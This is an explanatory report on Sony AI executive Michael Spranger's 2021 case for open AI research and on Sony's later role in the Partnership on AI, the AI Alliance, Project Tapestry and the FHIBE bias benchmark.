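# Michael Spranger, Sony and the AI Alliance: the case for open AI research from 2021 to 2026

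## Spranger's argument for open research, 2021

In 2021 Michael Spranger, an executive at Sony Group's research organisation Sony AI, argued that openness reduces the risks of artificial intelligence. He meant publishing research and telling the public what a laboratory is working on. In the debate about open AI, the word now often refers to releasing a finished model for anyone to download. Sony Group later became a founding member of the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023.

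### Spranger and Sony's research companies

Spranger is a roboticist by training who has also worked on natural language processing and the foundations of AI. He joined Sony as an assistant researcher at the Paris branch of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, according to the speakers' bureau Seoul Speakers. He was chief operating officer of Sony AI when he wrote about openness in 2021, and later became its president. His World Economic Forum profile also lists him as chief operating officer of Sony Research, the company that now includes Sony AI.

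Sony (2019) announced Sony AI in November of that year, with Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, in charge. It planned first projects in gaming, imaging and sensing, and gastronomy, and promised AI that would be "fair, transparent, and accountable". Sony AI started work on 1 April 2020 as a subsidiary of the group. Three years later Sony Group set up a second subsidiary, Sony Research, and placed Sony AI inside it (Sony AI, *Sony Establishes Sony Research to Undertake Unprecedented Disruptive Research*, 2023). Kitano, by then the group's chief technology officer, was the first head of Sony Research; Tsuyoshi Kodera is its president today. In his 2021 essay, then, Spranger was speaking for a research subsidiary about a year and a half old, and his promises applied to Sony AI but did not bind the businesses that make Sony's cameras, games and films.

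### Four things that "open" can mean

Open science is the oldest and broadest of the ideas. Researchers publish their methods and results, and where they can their code and data, so that others can check and reuse them. UNESCO adopted an international recommendation on open science in November 2021, a month after Spranger's essay. The Olive Network quotes its aim of making scientific knowledge "openly available, accessible and reusable for everyone". An example from Sony is the 2022 *Nature* article in which a team including Spranger and Kitano described a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Readers of such an article can learn the method without receiving the trained program.

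Releasing the trained program is a separate decision. What a model has learned sits in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Llama 4, from Meta, is an example. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts the size of such a model at hundreds of billions of values, and notes that the developer usually keeps the training data and training code. The practice is common: *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had open weights. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks.)

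Open-source AI is a stricter standard, and its data requirement is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tested a draft of the standard, OLMo, a language model from the American institute Ai2, met it and Meta's Llama 2 did not. Some critics want all training data released. The Initiative accepts a detailed description where the developer cannot lawfully share the data, as with medical records, and argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

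In closed development, the developer keeps the weights and sells or grants access through its own service. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is one of two models that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) singled out as closed when it described the jump in AI's hacking ability in April 2026.

These kinds of openness are separate choices. A company can publish many papers and release no weights, or release the weights and say almost nothing about the data. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argued that they have different consequences. His distinctions are useful for reading Spranger.

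### The essay of 12 October 2021

In *Sony AI Values and Why They are Important*, Spranger (2021) named three values for the organisation: diversity, transparency and social good. Most of the section on transparency is about explaining the software's output to users. For instance, a chef who takes recipe ideas from Sony's software needs to know why it suggested them. The argument that openness protects against risk takes up little more than a paragraph.

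Spranger starts from the claim that AI allows great progress but carries considerable risk. Researchers may or may not be aware of the risks while they are developing the technology, and openness can reduce those risks by "exposing the technology during its development to a global audience". He also argues that balancing the opportunities against the risks is up to society, which must therefore know what research is going on and why. This requires what he calls organisational transparency. He therefore commits to sharing Sony AI's research results "frequently and often", to allow a global dialogue about AI, its risks and its opportunities.

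Spranger's case for open research contains two arguments. The first is about detection, because more people examining the research will find more problems. The second is about legitimacy, because people who will live with a technology should have a say in it, and they can't have a say in work they have never heard of. The legitimacy argument would hold even if outsiders never found a flaw that the developers had missed.

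### How well the steps hold

The claim that AI carries risk needs little defence, but the kind of risk matters for the rest of the argument. Spranger's concrete examples, from the essay's section on diversity, are pedestrian detectors in autonomous cars that perform worse on people of colour and hiring tools that favour men over better-qualified women. In both cases the harm is an unintended defect. The essay never discusses deliberate misuse of a working system.

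Some evidence supports the claim that researchers may overlook risks. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and 185 papers, about 10%, in effect declined to write one. The share was 25% among theory papers, though the organisers had told theorists that they could opt out. On average, statements contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and of "negative" 3.6 times, and synonyms of "strength" 1.3 times and of "limitation" 0.6 times.

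Word counts are a crude measure, and they don't show whether an author missed a harm or saw it and kept quiet. Ashurst and colleagues point to incentives to play down negative impacts. This complicates Spranger's remedy, because an author with a reason to keep quiet will not become candid by publishing more often, and outsiders would have to find the problem unaided. The same data support his insistence on a *global* audience, since two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution and only three had one in Africa.

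Exposure sometimes brings problems to light in time. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recounts an example. In May 2020 a university press release announced a forthcoming paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, and the next month a large group of researchers wrote to the publisher, Springer, to demand that it not publish the paper. Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and had been rejected, so the letter may have changed nothing. Still, outsiders were able to raise the objection before publication from the press release alone, without the code or the model.

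The reasoning is much weaker for misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when a publication helps people who want to do harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can apply it, and on how many people will work on a remedy after disclosure, whether an effective remedy exists, and how easily it can be spread. By these criteria, disclosing software vulnerabilities tends to favor defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, which is why security researchers tend to publish the flaws they find, usually after warning the vendor.

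Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning without checking that it fitted. Their main case is GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the full release of a similar model by arguing that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them. That is close to Spranger's argument. But no software patch can fix readers' inability to tell machine-written text from human text, and Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so they did not make a general case for secrecy. Their argument does mean that exposing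 a risk doesn't necessarily reduce it. A carmaker that learns of a biased pedestrian detector can retrain it, and the news is of little use to an attacker. But a publication that warns the public about a generator of convincing fake reviews may also show people how to misuse it.

The argument is also weak on timing. Spranger speaks of exposure *during* development, but he commits Sony AI to sharing results, which tend to come when much of the work is over. Sony AI unveiled its Gran Turismo program on 10 February 2022, four months after the essay, together with the article in *Nature*. The publication list in Sony AI's *Michael Spranger* includes a 2021 paper on an agent that learned to drive in the same series of games from screen images, so outsiders had seen some related work before the unveiling. That is more than many companies offer, but still much less than letting a global audience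 watch the technology develop.

The legitimacy argument holds up better against these objections. Bostrom thought that openness about an organisation's goals and safety measures was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, and that letting outsiders supervise plans and goals looked desirable. He was more doubtful about openness in science and source code, which would probably do good in the near term but could later tighten the race between developers and tempt them to skip safety methods that slowed them down. On this view, the best-supported part of Spranger's position is the demand that society know what a laboratory is researching and why, but his actual pledge was to publish results, where Bostrom saw a trade-off.

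The pledge was also in Sony AI's interest. As Bostrom pointed out, good researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputation. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to be open, whatever it thinks about risk. Spranger's essay ends by inviting readers to look at the open positions. A company's readiness to publish papers is weak evidence that it would share things it would lose more by giving away, though this doesn't make Spranger's argument wrong.

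Shevlane and Dafoe list what a researcher can choose to publish: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. In his essay, Spranger commits Sony AI to sharing results and to being transparent as an organisation. He does not mention releasing code, datasets or model weights, and he takes no position on whether a developer should ever hold something back, so the essay is not an argument for or against open-weight models. He was writing thirteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when far fewer people outside the field cared who could download a language model. Researchers already knew the question from the dispute over GPT-2.

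### What Sony was willing to disclose in 2021

A few months before the essay, Sony had not decided how open to be about its own ethics work. Vanian (2021) interviewed Alice Xiang, a senior research scientist at Sony AI, for *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future*, a newsletter that *Fortune* published on 29 June. Sony had said the year before that it would assess some of its AI products for possible harm to society, and part of Xiang's job was to study racial bias in the kind of computer vision that Sony's image sensors support. Her team planned to publish papers on its findings, but Vanian reported that Sony was "still debating" how much to share about the internal work. The assessments could in theory lead Sony to abandon a product, and Xiang did not want to have to publicly call a colleague's product unethical.

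The worry is understandable, because business units may well stop bringing their problems to an ethics team that publishes them. Such work can also go badly for an employer, as it had for Google when it ousted the researcher Timnit Gebru after she wrote a paper critical of large language models.

Sony's hesitation is technically compatible with Spranger's pledge, because he promised research results and the debate was about product reviews. But his reasoning applies to more than research results. If society has to weigh the risks of AI, a finding that a camera sensor's software works less well on dark skin helps it more than most conference papers do. In the essay, Spranger also criticised technology companies for showing very little of their processes and said that Sony AI aimed to change this, so the decision Sony was putting off in June was a test of that aim.

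### The Partnership on AI

By then Sony had spent four years in the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit where companies discussed such questions with critics and academics. Amazon, Apple, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded it to work out good practice in AI and to inform the public. Kitano represented Sony, which joined on 16 May 2017, according to Sony CSL's *News&Articles*. The Partnership on AI lists 22 organisations in that intake, including Sony, Intel, Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Safety was on the agenda from the start, and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that joined at the same time, chose to work on the Partnership's theme of "safety-critical AI".

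The Partnership was Sony's first collaborative forum on AI safety and ethics, judging by the company's own chronology. In slides on human rights, Sony Group (2022) begins the account of its AI ethics work with the Partnership, which Sony was the first Japanese company to join, followed by the group's AI ethics guidelines of 2018 and its ethics committee of 2019. Membership influenced the guidelines, which list the Partnership's tenets among their references, according to other Sony Group slides. One of those tenets commits members to "open research and dialogue" about the ethical, social, economic and legal consequences of AI. Spranger's essay is similar in spirit, and in it he named the Partnership as a group in which Sony AI staff were active.

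By 2021, however, the Partnership on AI had become more cautious about publication than Spranger. Its white paper of 6 May, five months before his essay, drew on two years of workshops at which researchers had disagreed sharply about how to balance open inquiry against possible harm. It advised research leaders to consider harmful consequences while a project is still an idea, and asked conferences and journals to set up a separate review for papers whose dangers might justify withholding them. The Partnership acknowledged that these measures could limit scientific openness. It agreed with Spranger that problems should surface early, but it relied first on review within the laboratory rather than on an outside audience, as he did.

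The white paper also noted that companies with internal review processes rarely publish the details, and recommended that research leaders ideally discuss their reviews in public and share the lessons. This advice applied to research projects, not products. Less than eight weeks later, *Fortune* reported that Sony, a member since 2017, was still undecided about how much of its own ethics work to reveal.

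## Sony joins the AI Alliance, 2023 to 2026

Sony joined the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, the day IBM and Meta launched it with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. Unlike the Partnership on AI, which was a place to discuss how companies should develop AI, the Alliance advocated a particular approach. It was launched "to support open innovation and open science in AI".

### Who joined and what they planned

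The Alliance's members included chip makers such as AMD and Intel, the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI, public bodies such as NASA and CERN, and many universities. The Partnership on AI was also a member. Sony Group was one of five Japanese members, along with Keio University, the University of Tokyo and the AI companies Sakana AI and SB Intuitions.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. Lazzaro (2023) pointed out in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* that all three had taken a closed approach. Weiss (2023) wrote in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* that the launch looked like an attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Weiss counted Sony among the "old hands of computing" that people had tended to leave out when discussing the leaders in AI. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's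 research laboratory, complained that the past year's conversation had focused on "a very small number of institutions", which he did not name. So the members had a commercial reason to favour openness, in addition to any principles they held.

The Alliance set itself six objectives. The first was to develop benchmarks and evaluation standards for AI systems, along with a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools. It would also support open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones, and the software needed to run AI on different makers' chips. The remaining objectives were training and academic research, educational material for the public and policymakers, and projects and events to encourage open development. Members were to form working groups in all these areas, and the Alliance would set up a governing board and a technical oversight committee. None of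 the objectives required a member to release a model or a dataset.

The founders' reasoning partly resembled Spranger's in 2021. They argued that more collaboration and information sharing would help people identify specific risks and deal with them before a product reached the public. But they relied mainly on shared benchmarks and safety tools, which don't depend on openness about models, since a company can run a public benchmark on a model it never releases.

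### Kitano's statement

Sony's part in the announcement was a two-sentence statement from its chief technology officer, Hiroaki Kitano. He said Sony believes in developing technology "in an ethical, legal, and responsible manner" for the benefit of "the creative community and society at large". He looked forward to working with the "diverse international open-source community" on models, data, guidelines and best practices that would make AI use safe and responsible.

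Kitano used the word "open" once, to describe the people Sony would be working with. He did not say that Sony's own models or data would be open. He did mention joint work on models and data, which goes further than Spranger's pledge to share research results, but he named no project, licence or date. Partners can develop a model together without releasing it, and it is much easier for a company to give away guidelines and best practices than models or data.

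Kitano also did not repeat Spranger's argument that openness makes AI safer. He described safe use as something for the partners to work towards, without saying whether publication would help.

His was also the only launch statement to use the word "legal". He didn't explain it, but Sony owns large catalogues of music and film, which gives it reason to care where other developers get their training data. Its interests as a rights holder could conflict with open data even where it favours open research.

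Other members were much more direct. David Spergel, president of the Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, said the foundation was "strongly committed to open codes, open data and open scientific literature". Rohan Malhotra, chief executive of the insurance technology company Roadzen, contrasted the Alliance with "the idea of AI being tightly controlled by a few entities". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI is better when developers build it openly, because more people can benefit from it, make products with it and work on its safety. But he added that sharing tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

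Clegg's last remark, coming from one of the two companies that started the Alliance, left room for members that kept their models private. Sony could therefore join, work on safety tools and withhold all its model weights without breaking any promise Kitano had made. But two sentences for a press release are too little evidence of a policy of secrecy, and the president of Keio University did not mention openness at all.

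### The dispute over "open"

When Lazzaro asked how the Alliance defined "open", Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, replied that it did not yet have a point of view and wanted a working group to form one. He mentioned different levels of openness and a possible framework for releasing models at each.

That is a sensible goal, but Meta's involvement raised doubts. Earlier that year, researchers had called Meta's description of its Llama 2 model as open-source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Lazzaro suspected that Meta, having fallen short of the established ideals of open source, now meant to change them, and asked whether the effort might benefit incumbents. But Lazzaro thought the mixed membership gave some balance, because CERN, the Linux Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions had also joined.

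The membership stayed mixed. At the end of 2024, according to a survey report by Spisak, Greco and colleagues, 35% of members were start-ups, 30% were academic organisations and only 19% were larger enterprises. But the worry about incumbents is about who directs the Alliance, and Joe Spisak of Meta and Dean Wampler of IBM led its *Trust & Safety Working Group*. The mixed membership is therefore a good reply to the charge that the Alliance was a club of large companies, but a weaker reply to the charge that two of them ran it.

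### Safety and policy work in 2024

The AI Alliance formed its first two working groups in February 2024. One, on safety and trust tools, was to publish guidance, improve the models and datasets that developers use to detect sensitive data, poor alignment and security threats, and settle on a definitive set of benchmarks. The other was to bring technical people and policymakers together and speak for those who depend on open-source AI.

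In a review of its first year, the AI Alliance reported that its safety group had grown to more than 230 people from over 40 organisations, and named 14 of them, including Sony. This is the most recent known mention of Sony's participation in the Alliance's work. It shows that Sony took part, but not who attended, how often, or what they contributed.

The group mostly produced tools for testing AI systems. It published a guide to existing tools and began a taxonomy of what evaluators should test for, such as safety risks and performance in a particular industry. It also released an early version of a software platform for running the tests, and a dashboard for comparing benchmarks and seeing which ones overlapped. All of this can help a company that deploys AI, whether or not it releases models.

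The Alliance's own members were still unsatisfied with progress on its first objective. Spisak and colleagues received 110 responses to their survey, about half from enterprises. The sample was small and came from within the Alliance. On average, respondents rated the importance of safety for their applications at about 8 out of 10, and two-thirds had not come across a use too risky to deploy. Their most common request was for better safety evaluations, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks. None of the report's 11 named contributors was from Sony.

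In December 2024 the Alliance also started an initiative to release large datasets with permissive licences and clear records of where the data came from. More than 150 people from over 20 organisations took part. The Alliance named only 11 of the organisations, including the Japanese chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron but not Sony. Kitano had mentioned data in his statement, so Sony might have been expected to take part, and it may have done so without being named.

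The Alliance's policy work was more contentious. It opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and sent comments to the US Department of Commerce on models with widely available weights. It argued that laws written for large proprietary models should treat open-source models separately, and that legislators should not hold foundation model developers unduly responsible for what others build with their models. The Alliance said each submission represented a broad consensus of leaders in its member organisations, but that isn't enough to attribute the positions to Sony, which may have agreed, objected or stayed out of the discussion.

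The AI Alliance's slide deck *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025) explains that each member chose one or more of six focus areas and could move between them as its priorities changed. A company missing from one group may have been working in another, or may have contributed without appearing in any public list.

### Two nonprofit bodies and a Japanese chapter

By June 2025 the Alliance had more than 180 members and had incorporated as two nonprofits (AI Alliance, 2025). One is a laboratory for research and education that manages open-source projects, and the other is an association for advocacy and industry standards. Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta became founding co-chairs of both boards. The laboratory's other board seats went to BrightQuery, a data company; Common Crawl, which archives the web; MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation; and ETH Zurich.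 The association's other seats went to Aitomatic, an industrial AI company, and ServiceNow, a software company.

Sony had no seat on either. It may have had one on the steering committee, which oversees the strategy and progress of projects. That committee has representatives of 20 member organisations, but the Alliance did not name them in the announcement.

Critics had worried that incumbents would control the Alliance, and the new structure at first supported their concern, since IBM and Meta held all the chairs. They no longer do. In August 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Annunziata as chairman of the laboratory's board, but nobody from Meta. By late November Annunziata was gone from the page too. The five remaining members were Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, the heads or senior staff of MLCommons, Common Crawl and BrightQuery, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher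 who had left Meta to co-found AMI Labs. IBM still has some influence through the staff, as the Alliance's lead for Europe works at IBM Research in Zurich.

Six days after it announced the nonprofit bodies, the AI Alliance (2025) launched a Japanese chapter. The chapter aims to develop AI suited to Japan's culture and economy, and open-source AI for industries such as manufacturing, semiconductors and shipping. The initial members were Aitomatic, IBM, JSR, NEC, Panasonic, Red Hat, Mitsubishi Electric, the National Institute of Informatics and SAKURA internet. Sony was not among them, although it had been in the Alliance since the first day, longer than Panasonic, which joined in May 2024.

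The list omitted Sony, the other four Japanese founding members and Tokyo Electron, which had joined at the same time as Panasonic. It therefore can't be a complete list of the Alliance's Japanese members, and Sony's absence doesn't show that the company had lost interest. The chapter's industrial focus may explain some of the omissions, though Sony is a large maker of semiconductors for cameras.

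It is unclear whether Sony is still a member. There is no known announcement that it has left, but since December 2024 the Alliance's main announcements have given its total membership and named only the organisations involved in each piece of news. The total had reached 205 organisations in 29 countries by the summer of 2026, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*.

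### Project Tapestry

In April 2026 the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, with LeCun as chief science adviser. The project is meant to let organisations in different countries train a large open model together without sharing their data. LeCun argues for opening up training because a small number of companies still decide what data goes into open-weight models and how they learn, even though most of the world can download them.

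The method is a form of federated training. Each participating organisation receives a copy of a shared base model and trains it further on its own computers with its own data. It then sends back the changes in the model's weights, but not the data. The project's maintainers review the changes, merge them into the base model and send out the new version for another round of training. Participants can also turn the base model into a model of their own, for example for a national language or an industry, and keep control of it.

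At a planning workshop in Paris in May, Nguyen, the project's chief architect, said the aim was to prevent capture. "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you", he said, because a partner has changed its business model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* also describes Wampler's plans for the system, which include a versioned history of contributions and a way to undo any one of them.

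The first test ended on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part, among them the Indian AI developer BharatGen and Monash University in Australia, and they exchanged only weights. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, halving how often the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse when the total amount of training was held constant. But frequent merging is hard when partners have unequal hardware. The Indian site had more computing power and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Training continued locally when a partner dropped off the network.

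The organisers also tried to adapt models to particular cultures by training them on suitable texts. This changed the models' answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change their behaviour in open-ended use. Asking a model questions may therefore be an unreliable way to check its values.

Keeping data local does not make it private, because changes in a model's weights can reveal something about the data that produced them. The AI Alliance has assigned one of the project's provisional work groups to analyse such leaks. Misuse is a harder problem. Under the design in the workshop report, participants can do their own safety training after they receive the base model, so the safety of each version will depend partly on who adapts it. The same work group is to develop constraints that preserve a model's safety, but if anyone could download a capable base model, some people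 could still misuse it deliberately, a risk that Spranger's essay left out.

Tapestry is still far from that point. The organisers hope to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and plan to attempt a frontier model in the summer of 2027 or later, if they can find the computing power, data and money.

In theory the scheme would suit Sony, which has valuable material that it is unlikely to put on the open web. But the Alliance has not named Sony as a partner. The named partners are BharatGen, Monash, Aitomatic, Stony Brook University and Flower Labs, with OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA joining for the next stage. Japan's economy ministry and its Information-technology Promotion Agency took part in the Paris workshop, in person or online, but Sony is not on the list of attendees. The new support that the Alliance announced for the project in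 June came from India and Vietnam.

Sony has meanwhile put money and engineers into a different shared model. In July 2026 Noetra, a Japanese company with investments from 44 companies and organisations, began full-scale work on a foundation model for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Sony Group is one of its four core members, with SoftBank, NEC and Honda. Noetra plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which should start operating in June 2028. Hiroki Totoki, Sony's chief executive, said Sony would apply what it learned to both entertainment and semiconductors.

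A company can belong to both Noetra and the Alliance, as NEC does through the Alliance's Japanese chapter. But Sony's membership in Noetra is a clearer case of it helping to build a foundation model with others than anything known from its time in the Alliance. Noetra has promised to release its models in stages and make them available outside the company, but it has not said whether the public will be able to download the weights.

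## What Spranger said and what Sony shared or withheld, 2024 to 2026

Spranger's known public statements since the end of 2023 are about responsible development, data and creators, and hardly mention openness. His research is more relevant to openness, as he co-authored a public dataset for finding bias and a paper on training image generators cheaply.

### Spranger's later statements

Spranger contributed three forecasts to insideHPC's *Sony AI Big Data Industry Predictions for 2024*. In one, he warned that companies racing to bring AI to market had to think about how it would affect people's lives. He expected "critical work from the AI research community around benchmarks and tools" to help make the technology human-centric, fair and accountable. This was a fairly safe prediction, because Sony AI had been collecting photographs for such a benchmark since April 2023. In another, he wrote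 that AI could find and remove human biases in scientific research, a much more optimistic view than his 2021 examples of biased hiring tools and pedestrian detectors.

In March 2024, Spranger discussed facial recognition with Eliza Strickland, an *IEEE Spectrum* editor, at the SXSW festival in Texas, under the title "Ethics in an AI World: Better to be Seen or Unseen?" Sony AI's *That's A Wrap* (2024) describes their discussion of the tension between privacy, in a society that fears surveillance, and the need for representative data. People who keep their faces out of datasets protect their privacy, but the software may then work badly on people who look like them. Publishing the data makes the dilemma harder, because outsiders can check a public dataset but the people in it lose control of their pictures.

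In February 2026, Spranger spoke with Tiffany Kayo of the investment firm Coral Capital in a podcast interview. *Advancing AI* (2026), Sony AI's summary of the interview, mentions his remarks on building AI alongside creators and on responsible development as a foundation of the organisation's strategy, but it does not mention open research.

Spranger's colleague Fred Gifford, a strategy lead, gave the most direct recent explanation of why Sony AI publishes so much, though he stressed that he was giving his own opinion. In Brave's podcast episode *LIVE FROM THE AI SUMMIT LDN*, he pointed to Sony's history of setting standards for whole industries and to the many researchers who had come from universities. He thought publishing the work on AI ethics was an obvious choice. He also offered a reason he called cynical: publishing is often "just not too dangerous" for Sony, because PlayStation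 is a closed system and competitors can do little with a model built for its games.

The Gran Turismo program fits that account. After publishing the method, Sony AI made the program available to players in 2023, but only inside Sony's own game. If Gifford is right, Sony AI's record of publishing game research is weak evidence of what it would do with a model that a competitor could use.

### Cheaper training for image generators

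*Stretching Each Dollar* (2025), by Vikash Sehwag, Spranger and three others, is more relevant to the debate about open models. According to the abstract in Sony AI's list of Spranger's publications, larger models perform better, but the pursuit of scale tends to "concentrate the development of these models among actors with large computational resources".

That concern differs from those in Spranger's 2021 essay, which was about exposing risks and informing society. People can read every paper a laboratory publishes and still be unable to build their own model, because they can't pay for the training.

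The paper is about diffusion models, which learn during training to remove noise that software has added to pictures. A trained model can then turn pure noise into a picture that matches a caption. The network in this paper divides each picture into patches, and more patches require more computation, so Sehwag and colleagues dropped up to 75% of the patches at random during training.

Dropping patches straight away harms the results because the network gets no information from most of the picture. The team instead ran all the patches through a small network, called a patch-mixer, before dropping any. The remaining patches then carry some information about their missing neighbours, and the large network processes as little as a quarter of the picture. This saved computing and reduced quality less than using a smaller model did. The team also used layers in which only part of the network is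 active at a time, and found that adding synthetic images to the training data helped considerably.

They trained a model with 1.16 billion parameters on 37 million images for $1,890. They estimated that this was 118 times cheaper than training Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and 14 times cheaper than the best earlier low-cost method, which cost $28,400. The model scored 12.7 on a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, where lower is better. They considered this competitive with much more expensive models.

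The $1,890 covers the computing for one training run, not salaries, failed experiments or collecting the pictures. A rich laboratory can also use the same techniques to train a larger model. So the method makes it cheaper to enter the field, but it doesn't necessarily bring newcomers closer to the leaders.

The team released the training code and trained weights, which went well beyond Spranger's 2021 pledge to share results. Sony has therefore published open-weight models, but only small research ones. Giving away a $1,890 model costs Sony little and doesn't show whether it would release an expensive one.

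One of the team's main sources of training data was Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned pictures that Google researchers had gathered from the web. The synthetic images came from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, whose developers had also relied on pictures from the web. Meanwhile, another group at Sony AI was spending years on a dataset with no scraped images. Spranger was a co-author of both groups' papers.

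### FHIBE, a dataset built on consent

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"). FHIBE is a set of photographs for testing whether software that analyses pictures of people works equally well for everyone. The paper's lead author is Alice Xiang, whom *Fortune* interviewed in 2021, and the last two authors listed are Kitano and Spranger.

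Developers who wanted to check their software for bias had few good options. Xiang and colleagues reviewed 27 datasets that researchers had used for such checks. Most were scraped from the web, only four included any statement that the subjects had consented, and the creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them. Researchers often had to guess people's race and gender from the pictures. An open licence doesn't solve the privacy problem either, because the photographer who grants it may not be the person in the photograph.

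Sony AI hired data vendors, which recruited people around the world to submit up to ten pictures of themselves, old or new. The subjects reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and other details. Everyone shown had to sign a consent form. Software painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and staff then checked each image by hand. Half the subjects earned at least 12 times the local minimum wage for their time.

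The vendors had to exclude residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington, mainland China and countries under American sanctions from taking part, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the four states, but each has privacy or biometric laws that make it legally riskier to collect images of faces.

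The vendors delivered 28,703 images, and Sony AI published 10,318 of them, showing 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. Faulty consent or copyright forms alone ruled out 5,855. Reviewers removed another 3,848 because they suspected that the person submitting the pictures was not the person in them. Xiang and colleagues think their ethical choices may have attracted some of the fraud, because vendors paid more for people who were hard to recruit. They then searched for a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed those too. The search was too laborious to repeat for everyone, so a few dozen similar cases may remain, including people who may never have agreed to anything.

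Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. The total comes to roughly $74 per published image, not counting the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At $10.75 each, the 37 million images in *Stretching Each Dollar* would have cost about $400 million, while the training run cost $1,890. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way at the scale needed for training.

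### What the benchmark revealed

The team ran existing models on eight tasks, such as detecting faces, estimating body poses and checking whether two photographs show the same person. Models tended to do best on people who were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on those who were over 50, dark-skinned or of African ancestry. But the pattern varied a lot. One face detector did best on a group of light-skinned women of African ancestry, and another did worst on a group of light-skinned men of African ancestry. (The researchers recorded pronouns rather than gender.)

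Detailed labels helped the team find out why models were less accurate for some groups. Face-matching models were less accurate for women, which the researchers traced to women's more varied hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, without collecting more women's faces. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair.

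Comparing FHIBE with FACET, an earlier dataset, shows the risk of relying on a single benchmark. Models were better at detecting people with darker skin in FHIBE and people with lighter skin in FACET. The difference in FHIBE disappeared when the researchers looked only at pictures in which most of the body was visible. A company that used only one of these datasets could have tried to correct a bias that was mostly due to posture and obstructed views.

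Xiang and colleagues also tested two models that link images and text. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of the people who used "he" and 38% of those who used "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2 sometimes said that a person was likeable "because she is a woman". When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what crime someone had committed, which has no valid answer, it gave toxic replies more often for people with darker skin and for those of African or Asian ancestry. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results don't measure bias in the leading models of 2026.

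Other organisations had made all the models named here. The article therefore does not settle how much Sony should reveal about bias in its own products, which the company was debating in 2021. Sony has given everyone a good tool for finding such bias, but the article does not include results for Sony's cameras.

### Free to use, but not open data

FHIBE is free, and companies as well as academics can use it. They must first create an account, give their name, organisation and purpose, and accept Sony's terms. The terms forbid training AI on the images, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias. They also forbid trying to identify the subjects, or using FHIBE to evaluate software for emotion recognition, law enforcement and several other purposes. Users may add to the labels and share the result, but not redistribute the images.

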